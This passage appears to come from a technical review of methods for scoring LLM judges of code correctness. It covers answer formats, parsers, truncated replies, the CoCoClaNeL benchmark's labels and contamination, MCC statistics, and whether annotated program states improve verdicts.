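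*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found larger losses with a longer form. On 100 hard maths problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with free reasoning but 52.5% when it had to fill in a nested JSON form with the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. When asked for the same content in ordinary prose, it scored 80.7%, so the longer instructions explain only a small part of the drop. Much of the rest came from replies that were cut off. 49% of the JSON replies hit the limit of 2,048 tokens, and raising the limit to 8,192 brought accuracy up to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without hitting the limit, so for that model the form seems to have disrupted the reasoning.

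Claude Sonnet 4.6's score barely fell on the same problems. Fan doubts that the strongest models are unaffected, because Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition maths. That drop is 7 problems out of 133, which could be chance.

GPT-4o scored 17% when its JSON output had a field only for the answer, and 58.7% when it also had a field for reasoning. The two Claude models did well even with the answer-only form. A developer who gives a judge a single "verdict" field may therefore unintentionally prevent some models from reasoning.

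Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, separated the effect of blocking tokens from the effect of the request. They tested open models with the same prompt, with and without the constraint, on school maths, competition maths and a task that involves joining the last letters of names. They also proved that, once the reasoning is fixed, blocking tokens cannot make the right answer less likely, as long as the format permits that answer. Let P(Y\*) be the probability of the right answer Y\*, and let Zₜ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t on the way to it. With the constraint, the probability becomes

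P(Y\*) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Each Zₜ is at most 1, so the result is at least P(Y\*).

For example, suppose that after its reasoning a judge gives "False" a probability of 0.6, "True" 0.1 and other words 0.3. If the format permits only "True" and "False", the probability of "False" rises to 0.86 and that of "True" to 0.14, so the right and wrong verdicts both become more likely. The proof works because a reply without a readable answer already counts as wrong.

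That way of counting greatly affects scores. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school maths when the prompt only requested JSON, and 86.7% with constrained decoding. The parser, the program that extracts the answer, had rejected almost all of its unconstrained replies. Nguyen and colleagues reject even valid JSON if the model wraps it in Markdown code marks, whereas Lee and colleagues search an unparsable reply for the answer. This difference may explain why constrained decoding looks helpful in Nguyen's study and slightly harmful in Lee's.

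The studies agree that the model should reason freely before it writes a formatted answer. With constrained decoding, Llama 3 8B scored 71.8% on school maths when it reasoned inside a JSON field, and 77.8% when it reasoned freely and then wrote the JSON. A verdict on a program is one word, which is much easier to produce than Fan's form, so requesting it in JSON probably lowers a strong model's accuracy only slightly. The reasoning about the program can be long and should stay outside the JSON.

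Models also follow some answer formats more reliably than others. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, had 37 models judge chatbot answers and tested the formats on 15 examples. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters were reliable when asked to put the verdict in double square brackets or to include a JSON object somewhere in the reply. They were less reliable when asked to return only JSON or to put the verdict at the end.

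### Forced choices and probabilities

Besides True and False, a prompt could offer the judge a third option, "unsure". This is useful only if wrong verdicts are penalized. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "unsure" earns 0. A judge that is right with probability p should give a verdict only if p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the threshold is one half, so the judge should always give its best guess. With c = 3, it should answer "unsure" whenever p is below 0.75. A prompt that allows "unsure" without stating the penalty leaves the threshold up to the model.

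*When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tested abstention on code. Qwen3 models had to pick the correct solution to a problem from two candidates. A pipeline that split the judgment into small claims chose correctly in only 20.7% of comparisons and declared a tie in most. It often generated the same questions for both solutions, so the answers could not distinguish them. When the researchers withheld verdicts on comparisons with identical questions, accuracy rose to 36.9% on the remaining half.

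By these figures, the pipeline was right on only about 4% of the withheld comparisons, so the rule was good at identifying cases the pipeline got wrong. But the same models were right on 73.4% of all comparisons when asked directly. The accuracy of a judge that abstains means little unless we also know what share of the questions it answered and how well a simpler judge did on all of them.

Researchers can also ignore the written verdict and read the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token. If "True" has probability 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, the score for "correct" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This method always produces an answer, needs no parser, and lets researchers adjust the threshold, for example to accept only programs that score above 0.9. However, a model that answers immediately can't reason through the problem first. If it does reason first, the reasoning has often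 already determined the verdict, so the probability may be close to 0 or 1 even when the verdict is wrong.

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested immediate answers on code. They compared the probability that six open models assigned to "yes, this function is vulnerable" before and after the function was fixed. The vulnerable version scored higher in 45 to 55% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The written verdicts did little better, at 50 to 57%. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations ranked 78% of length-matched pairs correctly, so the activations contained useful information that neither form of question brought out.

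Bouras and colleagues used token probabilities to decide how often to repeat their experiments. The models' average confidence in their verdicts was P = 0.963. For X = 645 programs, a margin of error ε = 0.01 and a 98% confidence level (Z = 2.33), the number of runs is

R = Z²P(1 − P) / (Xε²) ≈ 3

This calculation measures whether verdicts repeat, and a judge can repeat the same mistake. No judge in the main test reached an MCC above 0.26, so the confidence was far higher than the accuracy justified. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a judge that answered 1 or 0 repeated its verdict on 1,276 of 1,280 programs but accepted programs that were not valid code.

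### How a parser can misread a reply

All three HoarePrompt templates end with the line "Correctness: **True** or **False**". The model should replace this with one of the two words, but it might copy the line first. Here are two simple parsers that somebody might write:

```python
import re

def first_after_label(reply):
    m = re.search(r"Correctness:\s*\**(True|False)", reply)
    return m.group(1) if m else None

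def last_word(reply):
    words = re.findall(r"True|False", reply)
    return words[-1] if words else None
```

They disagree on all of these replies:

| Reply | `first_after_label` | `last_word` | Right reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the template line and stops | True | False | no verdict |
| Copies the template line, reasons, then ends with "Correctness: False" | True | False | False |
| Gives "Correctness: False", then adds that the function should have returned True | False | True | False |
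| Breaks off in the middle of "the function returns False when" | none | False | no verdict |

The last two rows show a drawback of HoarePrompt's verdict words. True and False are also Python values, so they can appear in a discussion of a program without being a verdict. "Correct" and "incorrect" have a different problem, because a careless search for "correct" also matches "incorrect".

A stricter parser can avoid these errors. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models that compare two answers, treats a copied list of options such as "A/B/Tie" as invalid, but accepts "A/B/Tie: B". Its parser also rejects conflicting verdicts and never infers a verdict from the surrounding explanation. Valid JSON still needs checking, since *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found judges of code comments that returned well-formed JSON with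 empty fields.

A second language model can read the replies instead, but it may supply a verdict that the first model never gave. Cichoń and Dmitruk had each of three models read about 5,200 replies that lacked a verdict line. Each model reported a verdict for more than 99% of them, split almost evenly between "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable". One of the three also tended to record a written "not vulnerable" as "vulnerable". Clear instructions can help. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a model that graded answers to cybersecurity questions recorded "NONE" when an answer mentioned the right option without committing to it.

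### Replies that never reach a verdict

When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the verdict is the part a token limit is most likely to cut off. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of chatbot answers, again not code, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. About 24% of the replies had no readable verdict. Explanations for this task normally take a few hundred tokens, so Ayyagari attributes the failures to the model repeating itself until it hit the limit. He had also set Gemini's hidden reasoning allowance to the minimum, which probably encouraged the repetition. In the same test, almost all of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies had a readable verdict. When Ayyagari enforced a JSON format with the explanation before the verdict, the share of Gemini replies without a readable verdict fell to about zero.

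He left the lost verdicts out of the calculation and dropped one item that had none left after ten attempts. Most items kept at least nine of their ten verdicts, so for the average loss to reach 24%, the others must have lost roughly four in ten or more. He could not identify a type of question that caused these uneven losses.

The treatment of lost replies can matter a lot, for example when a judge reads 100 correct and 100 faulty programs, loses 24 verdicts in each group, and is right on 75% of the rest.

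| Treatment of the 48 lost replies | Accuracy | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Count them as wrong | 57% | 43% | 43% |
| Read them as "incorrect" | 69% | 43% | 19% |
| Read them as "correct" | 69% | 19% | 43% |

The judge's replies are the same in every row. Leaving out the lost replies makes the judge look best, but this is misleading if difficult programs produce longer reasoning. Counting them as wrong, as one study of C programs does, counts the effects of a low token limit as bad judgment. A parser with a default answer can apply either of the last two treatments by accident, making a neutral judge look strict or lenient.

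A fallback for extracting answers can hide truncated replies. Fan reports no extraction failures, even though almost half of Haiku's JSON replies hit the limit. When the JSON was unreadable, his software took the last number in the reply, and 45 of the 49 truncated replies were scored as wrong. The last number in an unfinished calculation is seldom the right answer to a maths problem. With only two possible verdicts, a similar fallback would be right about half the time, so the truncated replies would be much harder to notice.

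The token limit a judge needs varies widely between models. In the vulnerability test by Cichoń and Dmitruk, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict line in 19.3% of replies with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 0.6% with 4,096 and none with 32,768. DeepSeek-R1 still gave no verdict in 11.0% of replies at 4,096, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash hit the highest limit in 10% of its replies. On the 90 pairs where they compared GPT-5.2's scores directly, the higher limit made no clear difference to accuracy, but both scores were below 10%, so the lower limit could not have reduced accuracy much.

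Comments in an annotated program give a judge more to discuss, so its replies may be longer and hit the length limit more often than with the plain code. A comparison between the two would then partly measure the effect of the limit. Requesting the reply again often fixes the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) tested judges on code and found that 11 of 6,204 replies arrived truncated or empty. All 11 were valid on a second request.

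### A sound answer format

For a test of judges on plain and annotated programs, this evidence supports the following rules:

1. The prompt defines a correct program as one that meets the requirement on every valid input, and specifies whether speed counts.
2. The prompt identifies the comments as a language model's inferences, which may be false. All other instructions are the same for plain and annotated programs.
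3. The judge reasons in free text before it gives a verdict.
4. The verdict goes in a separate field that permits only ACCEPT or REJECT, plus UNSURE if the prompt states what a mistake costs. Constrained decoding can enforce this field once the reasoning has finished.
5. The parser reads only that field. An empty field, a copied template or two conflicting verdicts count as no verdict.
6. The token limit is high enough that fewer than 1% of replies lack a verdict, and researchers request the missing ones again with the same settings.
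7. Researchers report how many verdicts are still missing, separately for correct and faulty programs and for plain and annotated code, and give the score both with those replies left out and with them counted as wrong.

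## Where do the labelled programs come from, and how is a judge scored?

Scoring a judge requires programs already labelled correct or incorrect. Codeforces, a large programming contest website, runs each submitted program on hidden tests and accepts it only if it passes them all. Bouras and colleagues used these decisions as the labels in their test set, CoCoClaNeL. It contains 645 Python programs from contests held between January and June 2024, each with its problem description. Of these, 323 were accepted and 322 rejected.

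For each problem that someone had solved, they took up to three pairs of submissions. Each pair consisted of a faulty program and the same user's next attempt, which was correct. Where they could, they added one faulty program that passed about half of the tests and another that failed only one. A problem could therefore supply up to eight programs, five of them faulty. Since the final set has almost equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, the extra faulty programs must have been rare, or there was another selection step that the paper does not describe.

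### Programs that almost worked

The pairs make the test harder because a program that its author fixed on the next attempt often has one small fault, whereas a random rejected submission might crash at once or solve the wrong problem. For example, a programmer might submit `largest` with the line `best = 0`, see it fail, and change the line to `best = xs[0]`. A judge that overlooks this line will give both versions the same verdict and be right about only one of them. Tidy code and sensible variable names don't help the judge tell the versions apart, because the same person wrote both.

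The selection also affects the correct programs. They come from people who had just failed, so they may contain leftover code from earlier attempts. Few, if any, of the programs in the set were correct on the first attempt.

Most of the problems are easy. Codeforces rates them from 800 to 3500, and a contestant with the same rating as a problem has an even chance of solving it at first sight. The average rating in CoCoClaNeL is 1206, and many problems are rated between 800 and 1000, because harder problems have fewer solvers and so fewer usable pairs. Bouras and colleagues point out that only 2 of 33 language models in another study had a rating above 1206, but that study dates from early 2025 and is weak evidence about current models. The programs average 25 lines.

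### Why the 2024 contests are no longer new

Bouras and colleagues chose recent contests so that the models would not have seen the problems in training. A model that remembers an accepted solution can compare a program with it instead of working out what the program does. The contests took place after Llama 3.1's training data end, in December 2023. The three Qwen2.5 models could have seen the problems, because Alibaba released them between September and November 2024, after the last of these contests.

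The problems' dates do not protect against contamination in models of 2026. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists training data up to August 2023 for Claude Opus 3, but up to July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026. The newer models could have seen the problems, along with the solutions and discussions that people post after a contest.

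Models with late training cutoffs could also have seen the labels. msv-lab's *CoCoClaNeL Dataset*, a public repository from the HoarePrompt group, stores each program with a label of correct or incorrect, and sometimes with an input on which it fails. A high score from such a model is therefore weaker evidence that it can judge unfamiliar code, although a late cutoff does not prove that it learned any of this data. Leakage could also hide a benefit from state descriptions, since a model that has already learned the label has less use for them.

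Newer contests solve the problem for a while. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026 in an experiment with a model whose training data end in January 2026. But a new contest problem may still resemble an older one. *CPRet*, a 2025 project on searching contest problems, warns that duplicates and near-duplicates are increasing. Hidden tests are also becoming less secret. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, has opened a waiting list for licences to use its hidden tests and more than 30 million accepted solutions as AI training data.

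### Planted bugs and pairwise choice

Researchers can create faulty programs themselves instead of collecting ones people wrote by mistake. They take a correct program and change one thing, such as a comparison or a starting value. This gives them as many faulty programs as they like, each with a known bug and a matching correct version.

But a change does not always create a bug. The corrected `largest` begins with `best = xs[0]`. If we replace `x > best` with `x >= best`, the function still returns the right answer for every list, so the label "incorrect" would be wrong. Changing the starting value back to 0 does create a bug, but tests with only positive numbers would miss it. Planted bugs therefore need good tests too. They also may not resemble the mistakes people make.

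A third option is to collect the mistakes of language models. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *CodeJudgeBench* by having models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro solve each contest problem several times. They labelled the solutions with the tests from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated problem collection, then paired one that passed every test with one that failed. The judge sees both and must pick the correct one. With similar tasks on code repair and test writing, the benchmark has 5,352 pairs. On the 2,103 pairs of ordinary solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 82% of the time and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

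The order of the two programs changed accuracy by as much as 14 points for some judges, so Jiang and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also sorted the pairs into difficulty levels by how many strong judges got them right. Judges will naturally score badly on pairs selected because judges got them wrong, so although many models scored below 50% on the "hard" pairs, this does not mean that those models are worse than random guessing.

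The same study tried single judging, in which the judge rated each program from 1 to 5 without seeing the other. About half of the pairs ended in a tie. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, lower in 7%, and the same as the incorrect one in 47%. Counting half of the ties as correct would give it an accuracy of 69%, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together.

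Choosing between two programs is easier than judging one alone, because exactly one of the two is guaranteed to be correct and the judge can concentrate on where they differ. A code reviewer with one proposed change has neither advantage. A pairwise judge also cannot report that both programs are wrong, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how it would do on CoCoClaNeL, where it judges one program at a time.

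### What the tests miss

All of these labels depend on tests. The worst errors occur when researchers lack a contest site's own tests and generate substitutes. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined CodeContests, a widely used training set that includes tests made by altering existing ones, and found that only 67.1% of its 1.18 million generated tests were valid. The rest broke the rules of the problem, for example by including a cycle in a graph that was supposed to have none.

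Wang and colleagues then ran the tests on 1.72 million submissions that already had verdicts from the contest sites. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. Some of these problems allow several right answers, but the tests accepted only one. A judge scored against such labels would lose points for recognising correct code.

CoCoClaNeL avoids these errors by using the verdicts from Codeforces itself, though the tests behind those verdicts can also miss bugs. As part of the contest, after a program passes the initial tests, other contestants can "hack" it by submitting an input that makes it fail. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) reports 393,382 successful hacks in about a million attempts, or 39%. This is not the error rate of the final labels, because contestants attack programs they already suspect and Codeforces normally adds successful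 hacks to its final tests.

More than a fifth of the successful hacks made a program exceed the time limit. Such programs may give the right output but too slowly, and the published selection rules for CoCoClaNeL do not exclude them. Bouras and colleagues list the description, input and output formats, examples and notes among the material they kept from each problem page, but do not mention the time limit, so the judge may not know it. Accepting a slow program because its output is right would count as a false acceptance.

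Hort and Moonen cite a 2023 audit of AtCoder's final verdicts that ran random tests on accepted programs and found faulty ones for 43.1% of 939 problems. A problem counts even if only one of its hundreds of accepted programs is faulty, so the share of accepted programs that are faulty may be much lower.

In August 2026, Xie and colleagues instead estimated the share of accepted programs that are faulty. They gave coding agents (language models that can write and run code) a problem statement and one accepted solution, and had them write difficult tests. They ran these tests on 20,375 C++ programs that AtCoder had accepted for 106 problems. An agent using GPT-5.4 exposed 589 faulty programs, or 2.9%. Adding the findings of four other agents brought the total to 906, or 4.4%.

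A failure counted only if a separate program confirmed that the input was valid and the output disagreed with a consensus of accepted solutions. Xie and colleagues still withdrew 125 findings, 123 of them on a single problem, after a larger group of accepted solutions agreed with the outputs that had been marked wrong. People checked 203 of the remaining findings and overturned none. The true error rate could be higher, because the audit caught only bugs that its tests triggered.

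These figures may not carry over to Python programs on Codeforces. Contestants who keep editing a failed program until it passes the tests may leave more bugs than the average contestant, which would make the labels in CoCoClaNeL less accurate.

*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an incorrect program that passed every test in the benchmark. The task is to find the highest possible total score from removing neighbouring pairs from a list, where each removal scores the difference between the two numbers. For `[98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96]`, the program returned 167 instead of 159 because it did not properly check which numbers could become neighbours.

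### From verdicts to one number

Let a be the share of correct programs a judge accepts, and f the share of faulty programs it accepts. A perfect judge has a = 1 and f = 0.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It depends heavily on the mix of programs: if 90% of them are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight:

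balanced accuracy = (a + 1 − f) / 2

The judge that accepts everything now scores 50%. When half of the programs are correct, as in CoCoClaNeL, the two measures are the same.

Balanced accuracy also connects single judging with pairwise choice. Suppose a judge sees a correct and a faulty program separately, and we pick the one it accepts, tossing a coin if it gives both the same verdict. If the judge accepts a fraction a of correct programs and a fraction f of faulty ones, we pick the correct program with probability 1/2 + (a − f)/2, which equals the balanced accuracy.

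Bouras and colleagues use MCC as their main score. Let TP be the number of correct programs accepted, TN the faulty ones rejected, FP the false acceptances and FN the false rejections. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Their explanation of MCC uses "false negative" for a missed bug, but in their results the term means a correct program judged buggy. This doesn't affect the score, because MCC stays the same if we swap the two classes.

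With n correct and n faulty programs, the formula becomes much simpler. The counts are TP = an, FN = (1 − a)n, FP = fn and TN = (1 − f)n, so the numerator is

n²(a(1 − f) − f(1 − a)) = n²(a − f)

The four sums under the root are (a + f)n, n, n and (2 − a − f)n. The root is therefore n²√((a + f)(2 − a − f)), and dividing gives

MCC = (a − f) / √((a + f)(2 − a − f))

The denominator is 1 when the judge accepts half of all programs, and smaller otherwise. If two judges have the same positive a − f, the one whose acceptance rate is further from half gets the higher MCC. In the HoarePrompt experiments, a judge that relied on tests written by Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 5.2% of the correct programs and 0.7% of the faulty ones. Its balanced accuracy was 52%, barely above chance, but its MCC was 0.131.

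Two of the results with annotated programs have almost the same MCC:

- Llama 3.1 70B: (0.895 − 0.692) / √(1.587 × 0.413) = 0.203 / 0.810 = 0.251
- Qwen2.5-72B: (0.667 − 0.409) / √(1.076 × 0.924) = 0.258 / 0.997 = 0.259

But the two judges behave very differently. These are approximate counts for an average run:

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted, out of 323 | 289 | 215 |
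| Faulty programs accepted, out of 322 | 223 | 132 |
| All programs rejected | 133 | 298 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 74% | 64% |
| Share of acceptances that are right | 56% | 62% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 63% |

Llama seldom rejects a program, and when it does, it is usually right, but its acceptances are weak evidence that a program is correct. Using Qwen instead would prevent 91 false acceptances but add 74 false rejections. Someone filtering training data might prefer Qwen, while a developer who has to investigate every rejection might prefer Llama.

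The comparison also depends on the even split between correct and faulty programs. If π is the share of programs that are correct and q is the share that the judge accepts, the general formula is

MCC = (a − f) √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

If 90% of the programs were correct and each judge kept the same a and f, the MCC would fall to 0.18 for Llama and 0.16 for Qwen, reversing their order. Only about 25% of Llama's rejections and 16% of Qwen's would be right.

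Readers can use the simple formula to check published results. For Llama 3.1 70B with the step-by-step prompt, Bouras and colleagues report a = 0.728, f = 0.514 and an MCC of 0.157, but the formula gives an MCC of 0.22 for those values of a and f. The false rejection rate in the same row is 0.329, which implies a = 0.671 and an MCC of 0.16. The 73% acceptance rate quoted earlier for this judge is therefore probably a misprint for 67%, and step-by-step reasoning hardly changed Llama's verdicts.

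### A perfect judge with imperfect labels

Suppose a share e of the programs labelled correct are really faulty, and all other labels are right. A perfect judge rejects those programs and loses points for it. Its scores are a = 1 − e and f = 0, which gives

MCC = √((1 − e) / (1 + e))

| Faulty programs among those labelled correct | Accuracy of a perfect judge | MCC of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
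| 2.9% (one agent's findings on AtCoder) | 98.6% | 0.97 |
| 4.4% (all five agents) | 97.8% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 95.0% | 0.90 |

At a mislabelling rate of e = 4.4%, about 14 of the 323 programs labelled correct in CoCoClaNeL would be faulty. So few mislabelled programs cannot explain why the judges' MCC is only about 0.25. If a judge treats them like other faulty programs, its measured a − f is multiplied by 1 − e, which lowers an MCC of 0.25 by about 0.01.

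Wrong labels matter much more for strong judges. If a judge disagrees with only 3% of the labels, a large part of that 3% could be bugs that it found and the tests missed. Someone would have to check those disagreements by hand to find out.

### Why three runs are not enough programs

A language model can give different verdicts on the same program, so Bouras and colleagues ran every experiment three times. They calculated that number from the formula given earlier, R = Z²P(1 − P) / (Xε²), and their arithmetic is correct. Here X is the number of programs and P is the models' average confidence, 0.963.

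The formula wrongly treats three runs on each of 645 programs as 1,935 independent observations. If we set X = 1, it gives the same margin of error for running a single program 1,934 times, although we would learn almost nothing about other programs from those runs.

Chance enters the measured a in two ways: through the choice of programs and through the model's varying answers. If the judge accepts program i with probability pᵢ, then for n independently chosen correct programs and R runs,

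Var(a) = (Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / R) / n

More runs reduce only the second term. For Qwen2.5-72B, a is 0.667 and n is 323. If each program gets its usual verdict 96.3% of the time, the standard error of a (its typical sampling error) is 2.6 percentage points with one run, 2.5 with three and 2.4 with infinitely many.

Reruns would help more if verdicts varied more between runs. The confidence figure may understate that variation, because a model can assign high confidence to one verdict after one line of reasoning and to the opposite verdict after another. msv-lab's *HoarePrompt Data* stores the three runs separately, so anyone can check how often the verdicts changed. However often they did, reruns don't remove the error from having only 645 programs.

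For a judge that accepts about half of N programs, the standard error of MCC is roughly √((1 − MCC²) / N). An MCC of 0.20 then has this uncertainty:

| Programs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 645 | 0.039 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| 140 | 0.083 | 0.04 to 0.36 |

The second row matters because Bouras and colleagues used 140 programs to decide how many passes through a loop to describe. Llama 3.1 70B reached an MCC of 0.211 without unrolling, 0.228 with one pass, 0.262 with three and 0.231 with five. The difference between three and five passes is about two verdicts. The model judged the same programs in all four settings, so the comparison is more precise than the separate intervals suggest, but two verdicts are still very little evidence. A better reason to stop at three is that five passes used more than twice as many tokens.

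### Several programs from one problem

The intervals are also accurate only if the programs are independent, and those in CoCoClaNeL are not. Up to eight share a problem, and a judge that misreads the problem may be wrong about several of them. If each problem supplies m programs, and whether one verdict is right has correlation ρ with whether another on the same problem is right, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With six programs per problem and ρ = 0.2, it doubles. The 645 programs would then give about as much information as 320 independent ones, and the interval around an MCC of 0.20 would run from 0.09 to 0.31.

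The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the real one could be negative. For example, a judge that cannot tell a faulty program from its corrected version gives both the same verdict and so gets exactly one right. Its total score then varies less than it would with independent guesses.

Researchers can allow for either case by resampling whole problems when they estimate the error, keeping each problem's programs together. Xie and colleagues did this when they compared ways of writing tests for their 41 recent problems. Their agent's tests caught 14.3 percentage points more of the faulty programs than the strongest rival method's tests did, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 33.1 points.

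The same dependence weakens the separation between the pilot set and the main test. No program is in both, but Bouras and colleagues drew the 140 pilot programs at random from the same source, and they do not mention keeping each problem's programs in one set. If they split the 785 programs at random, a problem with six programs had about a 69% chance of appearing in both sets. Some choices made on the pilot set may therefore suit problems that also appear in the main test. Assigning all of a problem's programs to the same set would prevent this.

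## Do added states make the verdicts more accurate?

The first evidence for state descriptions comes from the maximum-product program, which has an indentation error. Bouras and colleagues wrote six prompts to ask a judge about this program. They sent each prompt ten times with the plain code and ten times with the annotated code, and counted how often the judge found the bug. They did this at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is.

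| Judge | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% → 11.7% | 0% → 3.3% | 6.7% → 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 15% → 85% | 15% → 83.3% | 11.7% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35% → 85% | 48.3% → 81.7% | 51.7% → 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 67% → 100% |

The comments helped the three larger models a lot and the smallest one very little. But this result comes from a single program, which Bouras and colleagues chose to illustrate their method. The program is also faulty, so a judge that rejected everything would score 100%. Testing whether the comments improve a judge's reasoning or only make it more likely to reject programs would require running the same prompts on the corrected program. A perfect score here is also weak evidence that a model will catch other bugs. In the larger test below, Llama accepted 69% of the faulty programs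 even with comments.

### Results on contest programs

These are the MCC scores for each method on CoCoClaNeL, the larger test, which has 645 contest programs. The variant without unrolling describes each loop in a single query, without first working through three passes.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Model-written tests | Annotated, no unrolling | Annotated, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
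| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.055 | 0.085 | 0.109 | 0.119 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.137 | 0.123 | 0.096 | 0.158 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.169 | 0.193 | 0.131 | 0.231 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.161 | 0.157 | 0.099 | 0.209 | 0.250 |
| Average | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.109 | 0.179 | 0.225 |

Bouras and colleagues summarise this as a 61% improvement over step-by-step prompting. That figure is the relative increase between two small averages, from 0.140 to 0.225. The same change raises balanced accuracy from about 57% to 61%, which is roughly 25 more correct verdicts out of 645.

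All four judges improved, which is unlikely to be pure luck, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The choice of programs gives each score a standard error of about 0.04. If a model's verdicts with and without comments were unrelated, the difference between its two scores would have a standard error of about 0.055, and only Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's gain of 0.108 would be close to twice that. The uncertainty is probably smaller, since both sets of verdicts concern the same programs. Because all four models also judged the same programs, their gains are not independent evidence.

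The error rates show where the gain came from, and it isn't where the maximum-product example would lead us to look. The table compares the step-by-step prompt with the full method. (Llama's first figure corrects the probable misprint mentioned earlier.)

| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% → 70% | 48% → 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 44% → 59% | 32% → 36% |
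| Qwen2.5-72B | 71% → 67% | 53% → 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% → 90% | 51% → 69% |

Only Qwen2.5-72B caught more bugs with the comments. The other three models missed more bugs, but their MCC rose because they accepted even more of the correct programs. A developer who used Llama to keep bugs out of a product would be worse off with the annotated programs, despite the higher MCC. One possible reason is that a comment describing the code in the requirement's own words makes the judge more likely to accept it, whether or not the code is correct.

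### Why model-written tests rejected almost everything

In the testing method, a model writes test inputs and expected outputs based on the requirement. The computer then runs the program on these inputs, and the method accepts the program only if it passes every test. The four models wrote an average of 13 to 28 tests per program, and programs passed 36 to 45% of them. Only 3 to 8% of programs passed all their tests, so the method marked the rest as incorrect, including nearly all of the correct programs.

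Even a low error rate in a model's tests can make most correct programs fail at least one. If a model gets 90% of its expected outputs right, makes its mistakes independently, and writes 17 tests, a correct program passes them all with probability 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%.

Bouras and colleagues examined the false rejections by hand. In 58% of them, the model had described the logic correctly but got the result of the calculation wrong. It had misread the requirement in 19%, and in 21% the problem had several valid answers and the test allowed only one. (They attribute the last 2% to missing corner cases, though a missing test can't make a correct program fail.)

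One problem gives an integer x and asks for any smaller positive integer y that maximizes gcd(x, y) + y, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. For x = 10, the model's test expected 5, which gives 5 + 5 = 10. The program answered 9, which gives 1 + 9 = 10. Both answers are right, but the program failed the test.

So the 106% improvement over testing is relative to a weak baseline. The prompt for writing tests contains a leftover instruction to check `has_close_elements`, a function from an unrelated exercise. The testing method could be improved by having a model calculate each expected output several times and keep the most common answer, or by accepting programs that pass most of their tests.

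### Unrolling, comment placement and cost

Describing three passes through each loop raised the average MCC from 0.179 to 0.225. The gain was largest for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (45%) and smallest for Qwen2.5-72B (12%).

This table adds token costs to the pilot scores with Llama 3.1 70B, which led Bouras and colleagues to choose three passes:

| Passes described | MCC | Tokens compared with no unrolling |
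|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.211 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.228 | 3.0 times |
| 3 | 0.262 | 11.3 times |
| 5 | 0.231 | 24.5 times |

The evidence that unrolling helps is stronger than the evidence for using three passes instead of five, because Llama's scores on the main test were close to those from the pilot. On the main test, Llama scored 0.209 without unrolling and 0.250 with it.

The evidence on where to put the comments is weaker. In the pilot, inserting every state description improved MCC over the step-by-step prompt by 19.7%, while inserting only those after major blocks improved it by 62%. If the 62% improvement corresponds to the best pilot score, 0.262, then the step-by-step prompt scored about 0.16 and full annotation about 0.19. The gap between 0.19 and 0.26 is smaller than the standard error of a single score on 140 programs. Bouras and colleagues suggest that too much detail distracts the judge.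 This is plausible and consistent with experiments on recorded traces, but the pilot comparison can't confirm it.

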